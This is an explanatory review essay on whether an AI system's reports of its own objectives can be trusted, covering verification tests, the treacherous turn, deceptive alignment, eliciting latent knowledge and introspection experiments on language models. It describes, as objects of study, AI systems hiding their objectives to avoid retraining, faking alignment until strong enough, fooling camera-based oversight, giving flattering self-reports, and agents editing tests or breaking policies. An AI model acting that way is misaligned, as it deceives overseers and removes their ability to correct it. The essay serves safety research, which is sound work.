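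The passenger sees the car merge ahead. This is the best choice for an aggressive car, so d = 0, but it is 4 worse than the best choice for a defensive car, so d = 4. With λ = 0.5, the likelihoods are in the ratio 1 to e⁻², or about 1 to 0.14. The passenger's probability that the car is aggressive rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such merge would raise it to 98%.

A perfect reasoner could rule out the defensive car after seeing one merge. When Huang and colleagues assumed that people reason perfectly, their method chose only one demonstration, which taught real people poorly. Participants had to pick the car's likely path from four options in new situations. They did significantly better when the method assumed that people rule out an objective only if its best path looks clearly different from the one they saw.

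Even these demonstrations were not significantly better than random ones. People who had only seen the car merge ahead tended to think it always would. After the researchers added examples of each driving strategy, the chosen demonstrations did better than random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The method also assumes people already know which features the car's objective includes.

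Demonstrating an objective may work better than stating it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which many participants doubted a robot's explanations of its actions. Researchers are still working on spoken explanations. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a simulated warehouse robot described its plan to people who had to predict its goal. But demonstrations can also mislead. Huang's car chose informative ones because its programmers designed it to convey its true weights, and a machine with a different aim could show only its most considerate merges.

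### The fewest questions that would settle it

A person who doesn't want to rely on the machine's choice of examples could set it a test. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a test to a driver's test, and look for the smallest set of questions that would show whether a machine's reward function agrees with a person's. The machine passes if every action that is best under its reward function is also best under the person's, even if the two functions have different weights.

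Suppose the person wants a defensive car, with weights of 3 for closeness and 1 for delay. The tester first asks which merge the car prefers. It will prefer to merge behind only if it weights closeness more than delay. The tester then asks about a slow lorry, where overtaking scores 1 for closeness and waiting scores 5 for delay. The person would overtake, because the weighted penalty is 3 rather than 5, and the car will agree only if its weight on closeness is less than five times its weight on delay.

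A car that gives both answers must weigh closeness between one and five times as heavily as delay. If these are the only decisions it will ever face, it is aligned with the person, and the tester can stop. A question that only distinguishes ratios above eight from those below would add nothing. For a machine with weights w′, the general condition is:

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

This must hold in every state, for every action a that the person considers best and every action b that they consider worse. Φ is the expected total of each feature after an action, with later amounts counting for less. Each comparison rules out some possible weights, and Brown and colleagues use a standard optimisation method to discard redundant comparisons. In a small grid world representing an island, two questions were enough. One was whether the robot would rather reach its destination than keep walking, and the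 other was whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

In a driving simulator, where the researchers also had to infer the person's values, one six-question test was perfectly accurate with a simulated person. In a pilot using real people's preferences, a test was 72% accurate.

These guarantees require a machine that acts rationally on a reward function built from features it shares with the tester. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex and learned, that robots can ask about features they lack, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test. A more basic difficulty with today's language models is that nobody knows whether they have such a reward function. The preference questions also assume that the machine answers from the same reward weights that drive its behaviour. A tester could avoid that assumption by watching the machine act, but exact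 verification is then impossible because the machine might act differently the next time in the same situation.

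## The view that a capable system's account cannot be trusted unless it can be checked

Brown and colleagues could test a car by questioning it because they assumed it had no reason to give false answers. A more capable system might have one. If developers retrain or withdraw any system whose objective they dislike, a system with such an objective has a reason to claim one they approve of. Sceptics therefore think an overseer should trust a system's account only as far as somebody can check it independently.

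### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this worry famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a world in which self-driving cars have fewer accidents and military robots aim more precisely as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in an isolated environment and grow more confident in its behaviour as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results.

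Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where a system cooperates while it is too weak to get its way by force, then stops once it is strong enough. Test results can mislead researchers about this risk because a system can improve on the tests either by acquiring better values or by getting better at working out what its testers want.

A system may be truthful about its objective before a treacherous turn. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If asked about its objective during the early period, it could have answered truthfully, and the answer would have given no warning. Bostrom also suggests that a system might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that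 the engineers who investigate trust its successor more.

### Why a system might hide a wrong objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, describes how ordinary training could lead to such behaviour. A system is deceptively aligned if it has a different objective from the training objective but pursues the training objective for now, so that training won't change its own.

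In their toy example, a robot makes five runs through a small grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. Training can change the robot after each of the first two runs and then stops. If the robot goes to B during training, the developers' method permanently changes its objective to A.

- Go to B straight away: B reached once
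- Go to A twice, then to B: B reached three times

The same reasoning applies to answers. If the developers also asked the robot which corner it wanted, and retrained it whenever it said B, it would learn to say A.

The robot will hold back only if three conditions are met. It must care about future runs, or it would go to B immediately and the developers would notice. It must know that training selects for reaching A, or it would see no reason to hold back. And it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, or it would gain nothing by waiting. That expectation can be weak. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that training will stop after the second run. If it waits and then goes to B on the third, it expects to reach B 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 times, which is still more than the one time it would reach B by going there immediately. The robot loses nothing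 by waiting in this example, but one that thought its present opportunity unusually good might take it.

Further training may not solve the problem. Once a system always does what training rewards, its own objective barely affects its score, so training does little to change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect the objective to "crystallize" at this point, apart from random drift.

### What good answers are worth

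An overseer can treat a system's answers as evidence and update in the usual way:

Odds after = odds before × P(good answers | intended objective) / P(good answers | other objective)

If a system with another objective hides it perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. The overseer learns nothing from the answers, for the same reason that the CoinRun observer learned nothing from the training levels. The CoinRun researchers could at least distinguish between the possible objectives by moving the coin, but a system that recognises a new test as a test can keep giving the expected answer.

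But not every system with a wrong objective would hide it well. Suppose that developers question 1,000 systems, of which 100 have an objective other than the intended one:

| Kind of system | Number | Chance of good answers | Number giving good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 900 | 99% | 891 |
| Other objective, badly hidden | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Other objective, well hidden | 20 | 99% | about 20 |

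Of the systems that give good answers, 2.6% have a wrong objective, compared with 10% of all the systems, so the questions help. However, about 20 of the 24 systems with wrong objectives in this group are good at hiding them, and more questions of the same kind won't find them. Bad answers are far more informative, since 76 of the 85 systems that give them have a wrong objective. The sceptics' argument is therefore mainly a reason to distrust a system's reassurances, and it gives little reason to doubt an admission.

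### The diamond and the camera

Even a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone might learn to give false answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how this could happen.

An AI controls a vault built to protect a diamond. The vault has a camera and a vast number of moving parts, which the AI can operate in ways too complicated for people to follow. The AI relies on a predictor, a network that takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. It considers many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would keep the diamond safe, but others would let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

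To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the picture in front of the lens, so in a sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

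These questions are about the world rather than the system's objectives, but an overseer who could get true answers to them could reject a harmful plan without knowing what the system was trying to do. A method that can't get a true answer about a diamond is also unlikely to get one about an objective, which is harder to define and to check.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch the videos, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

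- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator looks through them for the diamond and reports where it is.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

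The translator reports what is true, while the simulator reports what people would believe. They give the same answers about scenes that people understand, so both would match every label on 1,000 correctly labelled scenes. If people had mislabelled three of those scenes, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels because it would reproduce the mistakes, while the translator would match 997. Apart from such mistakes, the reporters differ only when a plan is too clever for people to understand, and then the simulator answers that the diamond is safe because people would believe it is.

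Better training data would help only up to a point. A person could secretly tamper with the camera and label the scene herself, which would catch a reporter that only imitated what onlookers believed. But a simulator that reasoned more thoroughly in human terms, and checked for every trick a person might think of, would also label her scene correctly. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might acquire knowledge through training with far fewer resources than people would need to acquire it by doing science.

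### Penalties and counterexamples

Since the two reporters can have identical scores, Christiano and colleagues look for some other difference that training could penalise:

Total loss = wrong answers + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should favour the one with the lower penalty. For each proposed penalty, the researchers try to describe a plausible situation in which training would still favour the simulator. If they can, they reject the proposal.

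Penalising complexity favours the translator over the simulator only when the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. Suppose it takes 10 million bits to describe human reasoning. A translator might need 2 million bits for a predictor that represents the world as solid objects, and 30 million for one that represents it as atoms. The simulator stays the same size, so in the second case it is simpler and the penalty favours it.

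Another option is to penalise computation. The simulator has to work out a belief each time, while the translator can look up an answer the predictor has already computed. Here too, a large enough predictor could reverse the advantage. If it has ten trillion variables, consulting even a small share of them takes a lot of computation, while human-style reasoning about easy training scenes may be quick. Harder scenes wouldn't necessarily help, because a very hard problem, such as breaking a code, might defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the one about complexity, and leave open whether someone could design a dataset on which the honest strategy needs less computation.

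Overseers could also check answers against one another. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating people. These checks would fail against a reporter that works out which checks people can apply and tells a consistent story across all of them. This might take more computation than telling the truth. If so, combining consistency checks with a computation penalty could work. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against consistency checks as far from watertight.

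In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose ways of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but no solution. One prize-winning idea concerned a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching could see it. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while one that simulates a human observer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps, but that would also penalise an honest reporter if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely alter the predictor's internal state but would greatly change the world it described, so the honest answer would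 have to jump too.

### What theory has established since

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They define an honest answer as the system's own best guess, and compare it with the answer of an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator with any kind of grader in place of the human. For a question about some fact Y:

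- Honest answer: the value y with the highest P(Y = y | what the system observes), by the system's own beliefs
- Simulator's answer: the value y with the highest P(Y = y | what the grader observes)

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty to train a system. If her mistakes follow a learnable pattern, the theorem implies that every system capable enough to maximise its reward in all circumstances will be a simulator. If she makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere, the training may produce either an honest system or a simulator. A method that judges systems only by their behaviour, and has no preference between equally capable ones, cannot guarantee the honest one.

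The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training finds some kinds of solution more easily than others, even when they score equally well, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which avoids the translation problem that most worried Christiano.

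The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking inside the predictor to explain why it normally expects to see the diamond, which is that light bounces off a stable object. For a new plan, the overseer would check whether that explanation still holds. If the diamond appears for some other reason, somebody may have tampered with the camera. The same test might reveal that a deceptively aligned system was giving its usual answers for an unusual reason. Years later, the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says that this idea is mostly on hold and that nobody seems able to spell out how it would work.

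ARC now works mainly on predicting a network's behaviour from its weights instead of by running it on examples. If a model did something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Analysing the weights might find it without running any examples. So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and according to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of that kind. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that anyone knows how to decide which parts of a model are worth explaining, although a later reply suggests that the newer plan avoids this problem.

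### What experiments have found

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, could often recover the right answer anyway, even for problems harder than those the probes were trained on. This suggests that the models represented the right answer separately from the answer they were going to give. But they had learned to give wrong answers in one narrow context, and had no incentive to deceive whoever trained the probe.

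Probes did worse in tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The tests covered methods that learn from easy examples and methods that need no labels. One method that needs no labels looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so does any consistent person's opinion. On political statements from a fact-checking website, most methods detected whether a statement was left- or right-wing when the prompt asked whether it was true. No method did reliably well, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used fairly small models, but they show that a consistency check can, in practice, detect something other than truth.

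Researchers have also overcome deliberate concealment in some cases. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of a model's reply and let the model continue. But this method almost never worked on the replica of Anthropic's auditing-game model, so success against one kind of concealment is weak evidence of success against another.

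*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method in which developers train a model to answer for graders of varying quality, then ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. If models extrapolate well, this could draw out knowledge that no real grader has. But no ideal grader scores the model during training, so the model could instead learn to imitate a slightly better version of the graders it was trained with.

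### How much depends on future systems

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether their three conditions are possible from whether they are likely. The condition that a system understands its training now looks easiest to meet. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems are already fully aware that people are evaluating them. There is much less reason to think current systems have objectives that last beyond the task at hand, and he describes them as obsessively focused on short-term goals. But he worries that training might eventually produce a system with long-term ambitions by chance. If such a system wanted to be widely deployed, it would look aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce those ambitions.

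A deceptively aligned system has to work out what its developers want and when it is safe to stop providing it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this might take more computation than simply having the intended objective, which would make deception less likely if training favours solutions that need less computation. But a system can give misleading answers without a long-term plan. If its only objective is a high score, it will tell a fallible judge what the judge wants to hear.

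Christiano and colleagues describe two positions that optimists tend to take. The first is that ELK will turn out to be easy, because reporters trained on simple questions will also answer hard ones honestly. There is some basis for this. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and ARC sees little reason to expect the simulator to be easier to learn in small artificial versions of the problem. The probe results and some experiments on honesty training also support this view, though Canavan and colleagues' results do not. The second position is that developers can get by with weaker systems, whose work people can still check, and use them to help solve the problem before building stronger ones.

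*Is ELK enough?* describes predictors for which even a perfect translator would report that the diamond was in the vault, regardless of where it really was, although the plan contained enough information to locate it.

ARC rejects any method with a plausible counterexample because its researchers fear that methods which work on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find replacements. Oversight may not need so high a standard. Christiano himself gives existing methods a 20% to 30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. In a reply to a critic below *Returning to ARC*, he explains that methods "break down" when developers can no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. He also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

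Whether an imperfect reporter is good enough depends partly on how developers use it. Suppose the vault's AI considers 10,000 plans, 100 of which involve tampering with the camera, and the reporter exposes 98 of those. An overseer who picked one of the remaining 9,902 plans at random would have about a 0.02% chance of getting a bad one. But if the AI carries out whichever approved plan has the best-looking video, and a faked video can look better than any real one, it will pick one of the two bad plans every time. The reporter is therefore much less safe as a filter on a search for the best-looking plan than as a check on plans chosen for other reasons.

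## Do models have objectives they can know about?

A deceptively aligned system has an objective, knows what it is and conceals it. Training for honesty also assumes that a model knows its objective, because it can only get a model to report what it already knows about itself. But today's language models may have no stable objective, only a succession of characters that they play. Or they might have an objective but be unable to tell what it is, just as people often can't tell what made them prefer one thing to another.

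### Playing a character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot's behavior is best understood as playing a character. A language model learns to continue text by and about many different people, real and invented. When a conversation opens with a description of a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would probably say. On this view, if it then says that it wants to help, the wish belongs to the character, much as the love an actor declares for Juliet belongs to Romeo.

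Their example is the game of Twenty Questions. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it. A model may say it has picked an object when it hasn't. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the model names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. A model could state an objective in the same way. The objective would fit everything the model had done so far without having guided any of it.

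Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a model that is only playing a character bent on survival could still do real damage if it can send emails or use other tools. If they are right that models play characters, a true explanation of a model's objectives would describe the character it is playing now, and an auditor would also need to know how reliably the same character appears in other conversations.

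### How steady the character is

Developers train chat models to play mostly one character, the assistant, which might be stable enough to have objectives. One test is whether its preferences are consistent, since a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no ranking that could guide its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to a single ranking.

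Those are stated preferences, and a model's behaviour may reveal different ones. *Strangers to Themselves* cites five studies, including *Utility Engineering*, in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. It also cites four that found persistent gaps between the two. In one of those four, models that gave unbiased answers to explicit questions still formed biased associations.

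The paper's own measurements bear on whether there is anything individual to report. Its researchers measured how 12 models behaved across the conditions of nine tests, such as how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in law, physics and other subjects. Let r be the correlation between one model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow:

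Share specific to the model = 1 − (r / c)²

If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 0.56. The actual shares ranged from about 0.04, for which school and university subjects models found hard, to about 0.97, for whether agents broke policies. So models have repeatable tendencies of their own, at least within a given test.

Those tendencies did not carry over well to new situations. When the researchers generated fresh scenarios from descriptions of the original ones and measured the same models again, the new rates correlated with the old at only +0.14 on average. The exception was a test of agents behaving harmfully to reach their goals, where the correlation was +0.56. The fresh scenarios may have been poor copies, but the result is also consistent with small details of a situation largely determining what a model does. A coding assistant that edits the tests in one project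 and fixes the bug in the next might have no single objective that explains both.

The evidence is against the strongest form of the role-play view, in which nothing lasts beyond the conversation. But it doesn't establish that assistants have objectives broad enough to predict their behavior in untested situations.

### How people misreport their reasons

Even if a model has a stable objective, it might not be able to know what that objective is. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) makes the best-known case that people lack this kind of self-knowledge. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly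 all said it had not.

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. They concluded that participants were applying shared ideas about why people do things, rather than observing the causes of their own behaviour. These ideas are sometimes right, so a shopper who says she chose the cheaper pair because of the price may be correct even if she did not introspect.

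Later studies, by Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) among others, have asked people how heavily they weigh different considerations when choosing, and the results are less bleak. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best correlation so far between people's answers and their actual choices is about 0.80.

### Tendencies that nobody described

To test whether a model can report what drives it, researchers need a tendency that the model could not have read about. Jan Betley and colleagues created such tendencies by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries, without ever describing the behaviour in words. When asked afterwards about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, a model would answer "Risk-seeking".

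Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets this as a use of privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the training may simply have taught the model to call itself risk-seeking as well as to take risks. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that adding a single vector to a model's activations could reproduce nearly all of the effect of such training. The vector may make anything to do with risk more likely, including both risky choices and the word "risky". The model's report would then be true and have the same cause as its behaviour, even though the model had not examined itself. An auditor might be satisfied with such a report, but the effect was specific to each kind of task, so success with lotteries gives little reason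 to trust a model's account of anything else.

"Risk-seeking" is also a very coarse description. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report exact preferences. They invented 100 characters, each making one type of decision, and gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats according to ceiling height, floor area and three other features. With each attribute x scaled from 0 to 1, and w its weight:

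Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Suppose only two attributes mattered, with weights of +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area gets 72 − 32 = 40. Another that scores 0.6 for height and 0.1 for area gets 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character. The training examples never included the weights, and common sense would not help the models guess them.

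The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from new choices it made, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They also trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights.

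| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models had evidently learned something about their preferences that the original models could not guess. GPT-4o's reports explained about 29% of the variance in its actual weights before training on reports and about 55% afterwards. The gain on untrained preferences gives hope that general self-knowledge can be trained, but it is weaker evidence that the models have access to their own preferences, because an outsider could probably also guess what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal.

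These results also fit the role-play view better than they might seem to, because the preferences belonged to characters. One model had a hundred characters and could report each character's preferences separately.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, testing it at different points in training. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). By a later checkpoint these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately. The early checkpoint shows that a model can act on a preference without being able to state it. Nothing suggests that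 the model was withholding the answer, so more honesty would not have helped.

The researchers propose that reports depend on machinery the model already had, which can use a preference only if the preference appears in an early enough layer. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training all the layers produced poor reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced markedly better ones.

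### Whether an outsider could do as well

A model's accurate reports about itself show privileged access only if another model with the same information predicts its behavior less accurately. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the standard test for this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model to predict its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number, or what the second letter of its answer would be. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning. They fine-tuned it on up to 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested how well each predicted the first model's responses to new kinds of prompt.

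Meta's Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without asking it any further questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

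"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and report "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story before its first word. If so, the result tells us less about objectives, because a model can know what it would answer without knowing why. An overseer could already find out what the model would answer by running it.

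The advantage disappeared on a question closer to objectives, whether Llama would give in to a user's doubts. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy.

Later tests are similarly divided. Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own internal computations. They found that a model explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones, on all three kinds of explanation they tried. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to match a simple method that looks up the most similar known cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other explanations came from stronger models.

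However, *Would this change your answer?* trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A model can sometimes tell its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a different model can work it out equally well from the same text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

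In these results, models tend to have an advantage when the answer depends on something they compute while producing a single short reply. The advantage is much less consistent for general tendencies, such as objectives.

### Answers that would fit any assistant

If models lack access to their own tendencies, they can still give plausible answers by inferring what a system like them would do, because they have been trained on a lot of text about AI assistants. This is Nisbett and Wilson's explanation applied to machines. *Strangers to Themselves* tests it by removing the reference to the model from the question.

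The researchers showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict how often it would behave in a certain way. Its predictions had an average correlation of +0.24 with its real behaviour. When they asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was +0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, +0.35. Each model's answers correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour than with other models' behaviour (+0.27 against +0.25).

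Models also showed no special insight when given their own records. Models that saw how they had behaved in some conditions of a test scored +0.19 when predicting their behavior in the rest, while a separate model with the same record scored +0.28. The most recent models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at reporting their own tendencies. Asking a model about "you" instead of a generic agent mainly made its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

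An auditor who asks a model whether it would cheat may therefore get a favourably biased forecast of how assistants in general behave. That forecast will be least accurate for a model with an unusual objective, which is the kind of model the auditor most needs to identify.

*Strangers to Themselves* offers a reason why these results are so much worse than Binder's. A model computes its answer to a single prompt as it responds, so training can connect a report to that computation. How often the model behaves a certain way across thousands of prompts depends on its weights as a whole, and that frequency may not be represented anywhere in its activations. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour can teach it these frequencies, but also changes the behaviour, so its reports partly describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

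This does not account for Plunkett's result, because nobody could infer random weights from a general idea of assistants. The two findings are compatible if models can report a simple preference that they use directly in each choice, but rely on general knowledge to describe tendencies that emerge from many different computations. Ordinary training could produce objectives of either kind.

### Injecting a concept

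Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic avoid some of these difficulties by changing a model's internal state directly, so the researcher knows what a correct report would be. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. In a new conversation, he then added the vector to the model's activations at one layer, at various strengths. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

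Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, did best.

A "yes" from such a detector would be much more useful than a "no". Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that the model detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" would then be conclusive, but a "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%.

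Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on motives. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for having thought of it. The model seems to have consulted a trace of its earlier intentions, which is a form of access, but it also gave a sincere-sounding account of an intention that Lindsey had planted.

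### Detecting that something is wrong

A model might detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected.

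In further experiments, when the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its reply, the model noticed the injection about as often but, at the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual, then guesses what it is, and that continued injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which an invented explanation follows a real signal.

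They also tried to establish whether models notice injections through direct access or inference. After injecting a concept into a model, they showed it a transcript of the experiment and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way, so a model reporting only its own state should have said no. At many layers, it said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers, it said yes mainly about itself, and in the first version of their paper they took this as evidence of direct access.

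They later lost confidence in that conclusion because the question about another model had used a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports became just as rare. A short prompt about another model produced many more false reports, though often still fewer than a short prompt asking the model about itself. The remaining gap favours direct access, but it depends heavily on wording. Even at one of the better settings, injections led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

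*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a different control. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that could detect injections often labelled these trials as injections too, and could not reliably tell the prompted trials from real injections when given both options. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple rule could produce the same results, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network gets too large. Such a rule would detect injections without representing anything about the model's own thinking.

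*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that the mechanism is more complicated than that. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, various features respond to injections in different directions and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The mechanism is absent before the model is trained as an assistant. It works less well when the prompt has no user and assistant roles, and when the researchers ask for a story about an AI reporting its internal state, the model claims to detect injections that didn't happen. This supports part of the role-play view, since whether a report means anything depends on which character gives it.

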